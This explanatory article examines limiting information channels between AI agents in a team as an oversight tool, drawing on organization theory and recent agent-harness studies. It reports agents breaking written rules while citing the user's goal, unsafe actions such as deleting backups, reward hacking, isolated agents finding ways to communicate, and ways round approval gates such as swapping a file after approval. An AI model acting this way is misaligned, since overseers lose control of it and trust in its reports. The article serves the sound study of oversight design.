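# Restricting information between AI agents in a team as a means of oversight

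## Agent teams, information channels and why organizations limit them

Restricting information between AI agents means giving each agent in a team a different view of the team's work, so that none can read everything the others write. Companies do the same with people when they set reporting lines and access rights, pass work along in design documents, and hide authors' names from reviewers. Designers of agent teams have adopted these arrangements mainly because they hope that a team with fewer internal channels will be easier for people to understand, and that one agent's mistake will have fewer ways to spread to the whole team.

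An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act over many steps. It reads a file, runs a command, takes in the result and chooses the next action. The harness is the software around the model that supplies the tools. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (Feng, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the formula Agent = Loop(LLM + Harness), where LLM stands for large language model. *The New Science of Managing Agents* (Lattimer, Chong and colleagues, 2026) gives nearly the same definition, a model plus a harness. In a team, the harness also starts the agents and carries their messages and files, so whoever writes it largely controls which agents can read what.

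Feng and colleagues describe an agent system by five elements: the agents, the resources they share (tools, memory, knowledge bases), the environment they act on, the mechanisms by which they divide tasks and exchange information, and the overall state of the system. An information channel is any route by which what one agent writes can reach another, such as a message, a shared file, a database or a summary. Nearly any of the five elements can provide one. A visibility rule is a rule in the harness about which agents may read which material. If a designer writes rules for messages but forgets the file system, agents can still pass information through shared files. A channel that the designers did not intend or permit is an unsanctioned channel.

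### Two extremes and an example team

At one extreme, the agents work from a shared board, called a blackboard in older literature, that every agent on the team can read and write. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), a guide from the company that develops the Claude models, gives the example of a research team in which separate agents read academic papers, industry reports, patents and news. When the academic agent posts a key researcher's name, the industry agent can see it immediately and look into that researcher's company. The team has no coordinator whose failure would stop everyone. But two agents may investigate the same lead, or keep answering each other's notes and use up computing time without reaching a result.

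At the other extreme, the designer fixes the channels in advance. The team's topology is the pattern of who can send to whom, which may be a chain, a star, a tree or a fully connected group. Usually a lead agent assigns work to the others and collects their results. Anthropic recommends starting, for most uses, with a version in which the lead gives each subordinate agent a bounded task. The subordinate works in its own context window (the text a model can take in at one time) and returns only a summary of its findings. Dividing information so that each agent sees only the part its role needs is called compartmentalization. Work then often passes between roles as a handoff document, such as a specification, a design or a test report. The drawback is that the lead becomes a bottleneck. If one agent finds a security flaw that affects another agent's task, the second agent learns of it only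 if the lead recognizes the connection and passes it on.

A team of ten coding agents might have one lead, three group leads and six workers, two to each group. If every agent can write to every other, the team has 10 × 9 = 90 one-way channels. If agents can write only to those directly above or below them, the team forms a tree with nine two-way links, three between the lead and the group leads and six between group leads and workers, which makes 18 one-way channels. For n agents the counts are n(n − 1) and 2(n − 1), so the gap grows quickly with team size. A team of 1,000 agents has 999,000 channels if fully connected and 1,998 if arranged as a tree.

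With a shared board, each of the ten agents needs only one connection, to the store, but information can spread as widely as in the fully connected team. All nine colleagues can read whatever a worker posts, and the post stays there for agents that join later. In the tree, a note from a worker in one group to a worker in another passes through the sender's group lead, the lead and the recipient's group lead. That takes four steps, and each of these three agents may shorten the note, alter it or drop it.

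Agent teams can combine a hierarchy with open sharing. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which one lead agent and 999 helpers worked to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language for writing proofs that software can verify line by line. The prompt set up a hierarchy in which the lead was to split the problem and assign the parts, and the helpers were to ask the lead when a task was unclear. But all 1,000 agents could read and write to one database, where they claimed tasks, shared notes and logged finished work. They completed the proof in 28.7 hours, starting from a list of 60 statements, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route and 47 lemmas from an earlier formalization. In that earlier project, the first attempts failed because agents lost track of the state of the work, and a platform with a shared graph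 of open and finished statements solved the problem. Any restriction on sharing therefore has to leave agents some way to keep track of the work.

### Legibility and error containment

Legibility is how easily an overseer can tell from the record what the team did, why, and which agent was responsible. The overseer is the person, or the monitoring system acting for a person, who must understand the team and be able to stop it. Suppose one of the six workers writes code based on a false belief about how the customer database stores dates. In the fully connected team, any of nine colleagues could have sent it that belief, or several could have after picking it up from one another. In the tree, only the worker's group lead could have sent it, and an overseer tracing the belief further back has to check at most three possible senders at each step.

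Error containment means preventing one agent's mistake or bad intention from spreading to the others or reaching the final product. If a worker in the tree announces the false belief, only one other agent hears it and may catch the error. The tree gives less protection against the lead's errors, which reach all nine other agents through the official channels. The two benefits don't always occur together, since strict tests may keep every error out of the final product even when nobody can reconstruct the team's history.

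Limiting what agents can read need not limit what the overseer can read, because the harness that enforces the limits also carries the agents' traffic and can keep a copy for the overseer. Martin's experiment instead combined wide sharing within the team with close observation from outside. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, an isolated virtual machine with no internet access. All its requests to the model, the code repository and the database passed through a single gateway. A classifier checked every shell command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions offline. The overseers could therefore see everything, even though the agents had a common store. Closing channels between agents would not have let the overseers see more, though it might have made what they saw easier to follow.

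The proof team also had a grader that checked each proof an agent submitted, so a false lemma could not end up in the result, whatever the agents had told one another about it. Few kinds of work have such a checker. The experiment did not compare different visibility rules, so it doesn't show how the team would have done if agents had seen less of one another's work.

### Why human organizations restrict information

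The case for restriction in organization theory begins with bounded rationality, the idea that people try to decide sensibly but have limited knowledge, attention and power of calculation. James March and Herbert Simon built a theory of organizations on this idea in *Organizations* (1958), whose chapter on cognitive limits moves from rationality through the division of work and communication to organization structure. As Augier (2009) recounts in *Cyert, March, and the Carnegie School*, they argued that problems are more complex than a mind can hold, so people act on simplified models that keep only the main features, and that the basic features of organizations follow from this way of choosing. A department is a simplification of that kind, since its members work on a small enough problem and are spared most of what the rest of the firm knows. Jonaityte and Warglien, in *Attention and Organizations*,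 quote Simon's later remark that a wealth of information creates "a poverty of attention". On this view, even a true and relevant message takes attention away from something else.

Organizations also restrict information because their members want different things. Richard Cyert and March, as Augier recounts, described the firm in 1963 as a coalition of people and groups with conflicting goals. The economist Oliver Williamson, who had studied with them, later added that people may pursue their own interest with guile. An organization that accepts this cannot assume that everyone who learns a fact will use it for the common purpose. Waites (2026), in *Artificial Organisations*, gives examples of the resulting restrictions: financial firms put a barrier between their advisory and trading divisions, and intelligence agencies divide classified material so that one compromised person can do only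 limited damage. From these examples and from separation of duties (splitting a sensitive task among several people), Waites derives the principle that an agent team's reliability should come from its structure, with individual members treated as unreliable.

How much information has to flow within an organization depends on its work. In *Organization Design*, Galbraith (1974) sought to explain why the uncertainty of a task is related to the form of the organization that carries it out, guided by Simon's account of cognitive limits. He treats an organization as a processor of information. When people can plan routine work in advance, they have little left to communicate, and a hierarchy with narrow channels is enough. Uncertain and interdependent work requires more capacity, which an organization can get through direct contact across departments, better information systems, or slack, meaning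 spare time and resources. The best structure therefore depends on the task.

For the ten coding agents, the effect of the tree depends on the task. If they are translating a finished program into another programming language, file by file, the tree can probably carry all the information they need. But if they are looking for the cause of an occasional crash, one group may notice something odd that another group needs to know, and the tree will delay or lose that information.

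Some evidence suggests that Galbraith's point holds for agents. Applying management research to agent teams, Lattimer and colleagues ran the same ten agents either as one group or as separate teams on a test called ProgramLab. The better structure improved scores by up to 13 points, and which structure was better depended on the task. On 23 of the hardest problems in a benchmark of research-level mathematics, agents working independently solved 35%, a team of four solved 57%, and an organization that worked in phases, exploring alternatives and then checking promising answers as a team, solved 78%. Each problem counts for more than four percentage points, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, the agents that shared nothing did worst, which suggests that isolation shouldn't be treated as good in itself. These results measure only success at the task, so they don't show how a team's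 structure affects legibility.

#### Near-decomposability

Anyone who divides an organization into parts must choose where to put the boundaries. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) offers near decomposability as a criterion. A system is nearly decomposable if the interactions between its subsystems are weak, but not negligible, compared with the interactions inside them. Simon's example is a well-insulated building with thick walls between its rooms and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the differences within each room even out in a few hours, while the rooms still differ from one another. After several days the whole building is at nearly one temperature.

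Let r_ij be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of difference between them. If the cubicles are listed room by room, the table of these rates has large numbers only in square blocks along its diagonal, and every rate outside the blocks is zero or less than a small number ε. As a result, each subsystem, here a room, behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run. Once the temperature within each room has evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building. Simon thought that departmental boundaries play much the same role as the walls.

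The thermometer example implies that an observer can follow a large system through a few readings. Of the 90 channels in the fully connected coding team, 18 lie inside the groups, 18 involve the lead and 54 run directly from one group to another. The tree removes all 54, and an overseer might then hope to follow each group through its group lead. But near-decomposability is a property of the interactions themselves, so if the payment code and the order code constantly depend on each other, closing the channels between the groups that write them does not separate the problems. (Conway's law is the observation that a system's design tends to copy the communication structure of the organization that built it.) Group leads also report in prose and may leave out a crucial fact, whereas a thermometer reports a real average.

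#### The watchmakers

Simon's best-known argument for hierarchy is a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Customers keep telephoning, and an unfinished assembly falls apart whenever a watchmaker puts it down to answer. Tempus builds each watch as a single assembly. Hora makes stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch. Each watch takes him 111 assemblies of ten (100 + 10 + 1), and an interruption destroys only the one he is working on.

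Assuming a 1% chance of interruption each time a watchmaker adds a part, Simon concluded that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch. He multiplied three ratios (1/111 × 20 × 20,000). Tempus must complete one assembly per watch and Hora 111, a ratio of 1/111. Each interruption loses Tempus about 100 parts' worth of work and Hora about five, a factor of 20. Tempus completes only 44 attempts in a million (0.99^1000) and Hora about nine in ten (0.99^10), a factor of roughly 20,000.

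That is too high by a factor of two. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, notes for a computer systems course at MIT, credits Nancy Lynch with pointing out the error and works through a correct method due to Tom Leighton. Let S_n be the expected number of steps needed to assemble n parts. The watchmaker must first get n − 1 parts together and then try to add one more, and with probability p the telephone rings and the whole job begins again:

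S_n = S_(n−1) + 1 + p × S_n, with S_0 = 0.

The solution is S_n = ((1 − p)^−n − 1)/p. For Tempus, with n = 1,000, it gives 2,316,257 steps. For Hora, with n = 10, it gives about 10.57 steps per assembly, or 1,174 for all 111, so Tempus needs 1,973 times as many steps. Simon had in effect counted each of Hora's attempts as five steps, the average number lost when the telephone rings. But nine attempts in ten take all ten steps, so the true average is about 9.6. Simon's figure of 4,000 is still cited, including by Waites.

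The same formula shows how strongly the result depends on the rate of interruption.

| Chance of interruption per part | Steps for Tempus | Steps for Hora | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 | 1,110 | 0.9 |
| 0.1% | 1,720 | 1,116 | 1.5 |
| 1% | 2,316,257 | 1,174 | 1,973 |

Without interruptions, Hora is slightly slower than Tempus because joining the subassemblies takes extra steps. The product of n and p matters most, since it is the expected number of interruptions in a stretch of work that must be finished in one go. Tempus is ruined when the product is ten but only falls behind when it is one. In an agent team, an interruption corresponds to a mistake that forces work to start over, and a subassembly corresponds to a piece of work that someone has tested and closed. More reliable agents would gain less from such pieces on a task of fixed length, but if people then give them longer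 tasks, the product may hardly change.

The parable supports dividing work into finished, checked pieces. It supports limits on information only where they help produce such pieces, which is less than its use in this debate suggests. Hora would have the same advantage even if he knew everything about the watch. Saltzer adds that Simon's thesis is about which complex systems survive, not advice to start with a hierarchy. A hierarchy may rule out a function the system turns out to need, it may adapt badly to new circumstances, and the right one can be very hard to find among thousands of plausible wrong ones.

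### What may not carry over to agents

This body of theory concerns people, and Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, argue that designers cannot simply give an agent system the structure of the human organization it imitates. A firm's incentives come from contracts, from how visible each task is and from the balance of risk and reward, whereas an agent's come from a reward function that its makers specify. The paper proposes a test for any borrowed principle. Let S be the agent system, R a measure of its performance and T a set of tasks. A principle H is constructive if it does better on average than a baseline principle H_0:

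E_T[R(S; H)] > E_T[R(S; H_0)].

The result of the test therefore depends heavily on the choice of R. A visibility rule might lower the number of tasks a team completes but raise the share of errors that an overseer can trace. It would fail the test if R is the number of completed tasks and pass if R is the share of traceable errors.

Unlike people in an organization, the ten coding agents may all be copies of one model. Human organizations divide work partly because people know different things, but the agent that writes the payment code has no more information about payments than the agent that writes the search page until the harness gives it different material to read. Copies also tend to make the same mistakes, as Lattimer and colleagues note, so ten of them offer less independent judgment than ten people would.

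Agents can switch roles with very little effort. A person may need years of training to move from programming to auditing, while a harness can turn a worker into a reviewer by giving it new instructions or can start a fresh copy as the reviewer. Some firms keep people in one department to avoid retraining them, but this reason mostly doesn't apply to agent teams. Switching still has a drawback, since agents that stay with one part of a codebase over many assignments build up context that improves their work, according to Anthropic. Xian and colleagues also point out that agents keep to their assigned roles with only limited consistency over long exchanges, and that standard theories of organization design don't account for this.

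The argument from attention also changes. Waites treats the context window as a direct analogue of bounded rationality, but Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) stresses that agents can grasp large bodies of information instantly and work for longer than people. Both descriptions are correct but incomplete, because the window is finite but holds far more than a person could read in the same time. Human overseers have not gained this capacity, so if limited attention justifies restricting what passes between agents, the reason is increasingly the overseer's limits rather than the agents'. The same Anthropic research gives a separate reason for structure. Agents work together efficiently when one can call another like a tool, with a clear request and a clear result, but they struggle as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy.

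An agent team can keep better records than any company. Simon remarked that formal hierarchy exists only on paper, since real organizations are full of other relations. Most of what passes through those relations goes unrecorded, whereas a harness can store every message it carries, word for word. Lattimer and colleagues point out that agents can also be rolled back, replayed and forked. A researcher could therefore run the same task twice from the same starting point and close one channel the second time, which no firm can do with its staff. However, the log covers only the channels that pass through the harness, and somebody still has to read it. Xian and colleagues expect monitoring to take more resources as the system grows, and fewer for specialized agents with a narrow range of possible actions.

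Agents also have no career or reputation at stake, so an agent cannot win promotion by keeping bad news from its lead. This removes one familiar motive for distorting reports, but models still invent facts, and Anthropic also lists reward hacking, the pursuit of a high score by means that defeat its purpose. The lack of a career also removes a safeguard. A banker who passes a secret across the barrier between divisions may be dismissed, and companies rely on that threat, which does not work on agents, to make people follow rules they could physically break. Designers can instead give an agent no means of opening a document, whatever its instructions or incentives. Few companies can do the same with their employees, and Waites makes this ability the centre of the case for artificial organizations.

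## Access rules enforced by software

To keep a document from an agent, the harness must leave it out of the agent's context window and supply no tool that could fetch it. Setting this up involves labelling the documents, assigning tools, assembling each agent's context and keeping a log.

### From labels to logs

The harness labels every document as soon as a person or agent creates it. In the ten-agent coding team, whose three groups write the payment, order and search code, the label might give the owning group and the type of document. *ClawMMU* (Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fuller label for agents' long-term memory, with an owner, a scope, the text's origins and its authority. Origins matter because an agent may copy a paragraph from a web page into a shared note, and other agents may then mistake a stranger's instruction for a teammate's.

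Each role then receives only the retrieval tools that match its labels. A payments worker gets a function that opens payments documents and none for the other groups' documents. This applies the principle of least privilege, under which a program holds only the permissions its task needs. If the harness instead gives every agent the same general tool for opening documents, it has to check every request, because having a tool is different from having permission for everything the tool can do (Zhou and Zhang, 2026, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*). An agent with a command line can also use it to print a file that its file reader is blocked from opening. *Secure agent setup*, part of the documentation for the open-source agent framework Apache Magpie, therefore describes one limit on the agent's own file tools and another, which the operating system enforces, on the commands it runs.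 An agent that tries a forbidden path gets an ordinary error, such as "No such file or directory".

The harness builds an agent's context from the agent's instructions, task and permitted documents. Designers can easily forget that text also arrives later, in search results, error messages and summaries of earlier work. Hu and colleagues' system checks labels whenever content enters the context, is stored or retrieved, or leads to a tool call.

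Finally, the harness records every read and write. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) lists what compliance guides expect in each entry, including the agent's identity, the person who authorized it, the data it opened, the result of the rule check and a timestamp that nobody can alter unnoticed. A record of reads helps an overseer more than a record of messages alone, because it shows which agents could have picked up a false belief even if they never mentioned it. But a missing entry doesn't prove that an agent never opened a document, because Jing also found that a log can silently lose entries when several processes write to it at once, and that the losses grow with the number of writers.

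For the coding team, the rules might look like this:

| Material | Lead | Group leads | Workers | Overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project plan and full specification | read, write | read | none | read |
| Interface documents (what each group's code accepts and returns) | read | read all, write their own group's | read | read |
| One group's tasks, code and notes | none | read, write (own group) | read, write (own group) | read |
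| Test reports and summaries for the lead | read | write their own | none | read |
| Log of reads and writes | none | none | none | read |

A designer can count the direct channels in such a table before the team starts. The three members of each group share a store, which gives six one-way channels per group and 18 in all. Each group lead also reaches the seven agents outside its group through the interface documents, which adds 21, and the lead reaches the three group leads through the plan, for a total of 42 of the 90 possible channels. The strict tree had only 18, but here the interface documents are meant to cross group boundaries. No worker can write directly to anyone outside its group, so a payments worker's false belief about dates can reach the other groups only through something its group lead writes. Faulty code based on that belief may still end up in the product, and preventing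 that is a job for tests rather than visibility rules.

### Written rules and missing tools

The designer could instead put the same table into each agent's instructions and give every agent all the tools, but agents sometimes break rules they have read. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in realistic work environments, found that the rule had appeared in a tool result in 99.1% of 1,016 violations. In 87 of a sample of 98 violations, the agent had written the rule in its reasoning before breaking it, and the most common justification was the user's goal. These figures cover only violations, so they don't show how often agents obey.

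A written prohibition probably helps. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), agents took an unsafe action in 81.0% of trials when no rule in the prompt opposed it and in 12.9% when one did. But the two sets of trials used different scenarios, and models tend to refuse some of the forbidden actions anyway because of their training, so the rules may not account for the whole difference. One scenario, the deletion of backups, supplied 83 of the 116 breaches, and without it the rate was 4.6%. Its rule was the only one with an exception, for deletions that the chief information security officer had approved in writing. The scenario was unusual in another way too, so the exception may not be the cause. Still, exceptions also featured in *Unfinished-Bench*, where agents most often broke rules by using an exception procedure after the normal one had failed.

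Other evidence suggests that agents seldom cross boundaries. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compared a one-page rules file with an enforcement gate for four coding agents. With no gate active, agents crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs with a neutral file. A scripting error left the gate on at three of the four boundaries whenever agents had the rules file, so the experiment can't show how well the rules file works alone. Even at a rate of 4 in 60, a team of 1,000 agents would produce about 67 crossings if each agent had one opportunity.

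Jing gave three models the same instruction to seek approval before dangerous operations, and they let most of those operations through. "A prompt is a request, not an enforcement mechanism," Jing concludes. Jing's software gate did much better against attacks, but it also refused some legitimate work. An agent can sometimes see that a rule doesn't fit the case, but it can't use a tool it hasn't been given, so a badly drawn access table will block good work as reliably as bad.

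A third option is to let a model read everything and decide for itself what to tell whom. *GateMem* (2026) tests this with assistants that serve many people from one shared memory. In one medical case, a relative may ask about appointment times but not about test results. The benchmark computes a score of

U × (1 − A) × (1 − F),

where U is the share of legitimate requests that the assistant answers properly, A its failure rate on requests for protected information and F its failure rate on information that somebody has asked it to delete. An assistant with U = 0.9 and A = F = 0.2 scores 0.58, and one that always leaks scores zero however useful it is. Across 2,218 test questions, no method combined high usefulness with reliable access control and forgetting. Tool limits avoid the problem for any document they cover, since an agent cannot reveal text that it has never read.

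### The Perseverance Composition Engine

Waites built a document-writing team, the Perseverance Composition Engine, around tool limits of this kind. An agent called the Composer drafts a text, the Corroborator compares its claims with the sources, and the Critic judges the argument without seeing the sources. Every document in the system's catalogue has one of six visibility levels:

| Level | Documents and access |
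|---|---|
| PUBLIC | Material that every agent can read |
| CANDIDATE | Source material, open to the Composer, the Corroborator and the Curator (which organizes the catalogue) but closed to the Critic |
| DRAFT | The Composer's drafts, available within the active project |
| FEEDBACK | Reports by the Corroborator and the Critic, available within the active project |
| CRITIC | Documents that only the reviewing agent can read |
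| ARCHIVE | Historical records |

When the harness starts an agent, it supplies the document-listing functions for that agent's role. The Critic gets one function each for public documents, drafts and feedback, but not candidate_document_list, which retrieves sources, so it cannot open a source regardless of its instructions. Waites calls the restriction "constitutive rather than advisory". It is there because a reviewer who knows the evidence exists may accept a claim that the draft itself does not support.

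Blocking the function hides the sources' text from the Critic more securely than it hides the facts in them, because the Critic may still learn about the sources indirectly. It can read feedback, including the Corroborator's reports on which claims lack support, and these reports may well describe what the sources contain. A draft also reaches the Critic only after the Corroborator has approved it, so a Critic that knows the procedure can infer that the evidence exists.

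The labels are another weak point. The Curator, which is also an agent, maintains records that include the visibility constraints, and users can promote finished work to a more open level. If either marks a source as PUBLIC by mistake, the Critic can read it even if every tool works correctly. Waites ran 474 composition tasks through the system but did not test a version without the restriction, so the results cannot show how much these routes matter.

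### Separation of duties and the Chinese wall

The split between the Composer and its reviewers follows from separation of duties, the rule that nobody should both propose and approve a sensitive operation. Jing traces the rule to accounting and finance, and the US standards agency NIST now includes it in its catalogue of security controls. Software can enforce the rule incorrectly even when the roles look separate on paper. Jing's first gate approved a description of an action, so an agent could swap the file after approval and run something else. A later version tied each approval to the exact bytes of the file and let the agent use that approval only once. The coding team faces the same risk if a reviewer approves one version of the payment code and the harness ships another. Jing also cites a warning that agents may get around the rule by approving one another's requests.

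A fixed table like the coding team's restricts agents by role, but sometimes the right restriction depends on what an agent has already read. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) expresses such a restriction as a mathematical rule. The rule was designed for analysts at financial firms who advise companies and must not use one client's secrets to help a competitor. The model groups files by company and puts companies in the same line of business into one conflict-of-interest class. A new analyst may open any file. Once the analyst has read about Oil Company A, the system refuses requests for Oil Company B but still allows Bank A. An analyst who starts with Oil Company B loses access to Oil Company A instead.

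To apply the rule, the computer keeps a table of who has read what. Let x be a file's conflict class and y its company. A person may read file r only if, for every file c that the person has already read,

x_c ≠ x_r or y_c = y_r.

An analyst may open a file only if each file they opened earlier comes from the same company or from a different class. Each analyst can therefore read about at most one company per class, so a firm needs at least as many analysts as its largest class has companies. Even that many may not be enough, because analysts choose freely. If five analysts all choose Oil Company A, nobody is left to work on Oil Company B.

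Limits on reading do not stop indirect leaks. Suppose one analyst can read about Oil Company A and Bank A, and another about Oil Company B and Bank A. If the first copies Oil Company A's data into Bank A's files, the second can read about both oil companies. Brewer and Nash therefore added a rule that a person may write to a company's file only if that person can read no undisguised information belonging to another company. Information that the firm has disguised so that nobody can identify its source may circulate freely.

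Sandhu (1992), in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, objected that the writing rule makes the system unusable, since an analyst who has read about two companies can no longer write anything. Sandhu proposed separate rules for people and for the programs they run. An analyst may work for both Bank A and Oil Company A, but each program the analyst starts may read and write only one company's files. Sandhu reasoned that a dishonest analyst can always pass on secrets by telephone, so the computer should guard against malicious programs, and trusting the staff should be left to the firm. Agents fall between these two categories, because a harness can confine them like other programs, but they choose what to read and write much as an analyst does.

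In the coding team, a conflict class might contain the payments group's working notes and a set of hidden tests for the payment code. An agent that has read either one may not open the other. Suppose a payments worker reads the notes, and the harness later makes it the reviewer who runs the hidden tests. A table based only on roles would let it open the tests, but a rule based on its access history would block it because it has read the notes.

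*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes SEAgent, a system that uses a modern mechanism similar to the history rule. SEAgent keeps a graph of how information moves among agents, tools and databases. Each policy specifies a path to look for in the graph, a condition on the labels along it and the action to take when both match. A designer could write a policy that stops an agent that has read the hidden tests from sending messages to any agent that writes payment code. Zhou and Zhang note that such checks cover only the events the monitor observes.

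### Subagents with a fresh context

A human analyst cannot forget a file on request, but a harness can get much the same effect by starting a new copy of the model with an empty context. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, uses such copies, called subagents, to search large codebases and look into side questions while the main agent continues its work. Each subagent starts without the main agent's earlier reasoning, returns a summary and ends, so the main agent does not have to read its false starts. This is meant to keep the main agent's context focused on its task, but the same arrangement can supply a reviewer that has not seen the author's notes.

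Starting an agent with an empty context does not by itself limit what it can access. If the harness gives a new reviewer the same file tools as the author, the reviewer can still open the notes. Stored memory can also carry information from one copy to the next, and the result a subagent returns includes part of what it learned. Brewer and Nash warned against treating each program a person runs as a separate reader, because someone could then read about two competitors by using two programs. A lead agent could do the same by sending one subagent to the hidden tests and another to the notes, then reading both results. To prevent this, the harness has to add whatever the subagents have read to the lead's record.

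*PerMIT* (2026) addresses the related risk that a result may contain hostile text. One model reads untrusted memory but has no tools. The main agent can act, but it receives only a reference to the retrieved text until a person or a checking model approves the contents. This lets an agent pass along a document it hasn't read.

### A common store for 1,000 agents

Anthropic's computer-checked proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem relied on open sharing. A researcher and dozens of agents used a platform called Prove2Me for the first proof, in August 2026. Tianyi Peng and Shuze Chen built the platform with Henry Yuen and Kunal Marwaha, according to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University laboratory. Its graph linked each statement to the smaller statements that agents had split it into. Any agent could split a statement, and others could search the graph for unproved pieces that were ready for work.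 Each statement was stored with its proof in a separate file that Lean could compile independently.

An agent needed only a lemma's statement, not its proof, to use it. The platform thus reduced what agents had to read without forbidding them anything. After 11 days the team had a complete proof, and Anthropic counted 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 supporting lemmas and 13 million lines of Lean.

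The 1,000 agents in Martin's November run worked without Prove2Me or a researcher directing them. Of their 60 statements, 59 were milestones toward the theorem. Each agent wrote on its own branch of a shared code repository and submitted finished proofs to the main branch for grading. Anthropic chose a standard SQL database as the shared store partly because it could handle so many agents writing at once. No rule restricted which notes an agent could see based on its role. The 28.7-hour run used about a third of the earlier run's 6 billion output tokens and produced a proof one-seventh as long. The agents ran on a newer model and started with lemmas from the first proof, so the improvement can't be attributed to how they shared information.

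The sandboxes, the gateway and the classifier tightly limited what the agents could do outside the repository and the database. Separate sandboxes also kept agents from exhausting a shared machine. When agents shared one, Anthropic had to stop or restart more than half of its 100-agent runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out.

### Limits on knowledge and limits on reach

The Perseverance Composition Engine limits what agents know, while the Fermat harness limits what they can reach. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides the risk of deploying an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. Sandboxes and gateways mainly limit the damage, because they confine an agent whether it makes a mistake, acts maliciously or follows a stranger's instructions. Limiting what agents know protects confidential material, keeps a reviewer's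 judgment independent and reduces the ways a false belief can spread.

If one of the 1,000 agents posts a note with a plausible but useless strategy for a milestone, the sandboxes don't stop the other 999 from reading and following it. The grader will reject any false proof that results, but the team may lose hours. Dividing the database by milestone would let fewer agents see the note, but it would also limit how many see a good strategy.

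Limits on what an agent knows are only as strong as the limits on which systems it can access. Waites's Critic, for example, might read the sources without any retrieval function if it had a command line on the machine that stores the catalogue. Keeping agents separate also depends on limiting their access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate.

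Information can also give an agent access that its role was not meant to provide. If a worker on the coding team pastes the password for the live payment system into a shared note, every agent that reads the note may be able to move money, even if its role came with no payment tools. Zhou and Zhang describe systems that guard against this by keeping passwords and keys with an intermediary, which checks each request and carries out the approved operation itself.

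## Hierarchies that pass orders down and summaries up

While an access table limits what an agent can open, a hierarchy also limits what the agent hears about, because it learns about other groups only through the agent above it. Frameworks for building agent teams put a manager over the workers by default, as Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand note in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026).

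In the ten-agent coding team, the lead reads the full specification and divides it into payments, orders and search. It sends each group lead a brief that describes what to build and what to return. Each group lead divides its part between two workers and writes each of them a shorter brief. A worker starts with its brief and little else, and returns a summary when the job is done. The group lead merges two summaries into one, and the lead merges three into a report for the person in charge.

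Suppose a lead agent directs three groups, each with a group lead and two workers. Each worker processes 50,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) and returns a 500-token summary. Each group lead reads its workers' two summaries and sends the lead a 500-token summary of its own. The lead then receives 1,500 tokens about 300,000 tokens of work, or half of one percent. This compression lets one agent follow nine others. But if the payments code stores dates in local time and the order code expects universal time, only the lead can notice the conflict, because only it receives summaries from all three groups, and it can do so only if those summaries include both details.

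Briefs lose information too. If the lead writes "store prices as whole cents" and leaves out the reason, a worker that comes across a currency without cents has no basis for deciding what to do.

### Uncertainty absorption

March and Simon described the main risk of summaries in *Organizations*. Someone draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on the conclusion without the evidence, which they called uncertainty absorption. The receiver can no longer judge the conclusion directly and has to trust the sender. Some of this is unavoidable, since a lead that received all the evidence would have to redo everyone's work.

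Suppose a payments worker finishes the code for refunds. It reports that all 200 tests pass, that it could not test refunds in foreign currencies because the bank's test service was down, and that it assumed the bank rounds half a cent up. The group lead combines this with the other worker's report and writes that refunds and checkout are finished, all tests pass, and foreign refunds follow the bank's rounding rule, which presents the worker's assumption as fact. The lead above it, which covers three groups, tells the person in charge that payments, orders and search are finished and all tests pass. This may all be true, but it leaves out both the untested refunds and the assumption about rounding. If the bank rounds half a cent down, some refunds will be a cent too high, and the person has no reason to ask about it.

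Small doubts also add up. Suppose each of the six workers is 90% sure its part is right but reports it simply as finished. The lead then reads six reports of finished work, although the chance that all six parts are right is 0.9^6, or about 53%, if the workers' mistakes are independent.

In a company, the worker's caveat might be lost permanently. A harness still has the original report in its log, but an overseer would need a reason to open that report rather than another. A designer could require workers to list untested assumptions in a separate field, which the harness copies unchanged to the top of the hierarchy. A lead with six workers can read such lists, but 999 helpers would produce so many that some agent would have to summarize them, and caveats could be lost again.

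### Experiments on five-person networks

Psychologists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began testing communication patterns in the laboratory in the late 1940s. Alex Bavelas set out the problem in a 1950 article, and Harold Leavitt, who worked with him, published the best-known experiment in 1951. Leavitt's doctoral thesis, *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns Upon Group Performance* (1949), gives the details.

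Leavitt divided 100 undergraduates into 20 groups of five and seated each group around a partitioned table. Members could communicate only by pushing written cards through slots. Leavitt closed some of the slots to create four patterns, and five groups worked in each. In the circle, each member could write to two neighbours. The chain was a circle with one link missing. In the wheel, four members could write only to a fifth at the centre. The Y was similar to the wheel, but one outer member reached the centre through another.

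Every member had a card showing five of six possible symbols, and each card lacked a different one. The group had to find the one symbol that all five cards shared, and did this 15 times in a row with new cards each time. A group of n people needs at least 2(n − 1) messages, n − 1 to gather the information in one place and n − 1 to send out the answer. For five people the minimum is eight, whatever the pattern.

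| Average per group | Circle | Chain | Y | Wheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest correct trial (seconds) | 50.4 | 53.2 | 35.4 | 32.0 |
| Fewest messages in a correct trial | 19.6 | 11.2 | 9.8 | 8.0 |
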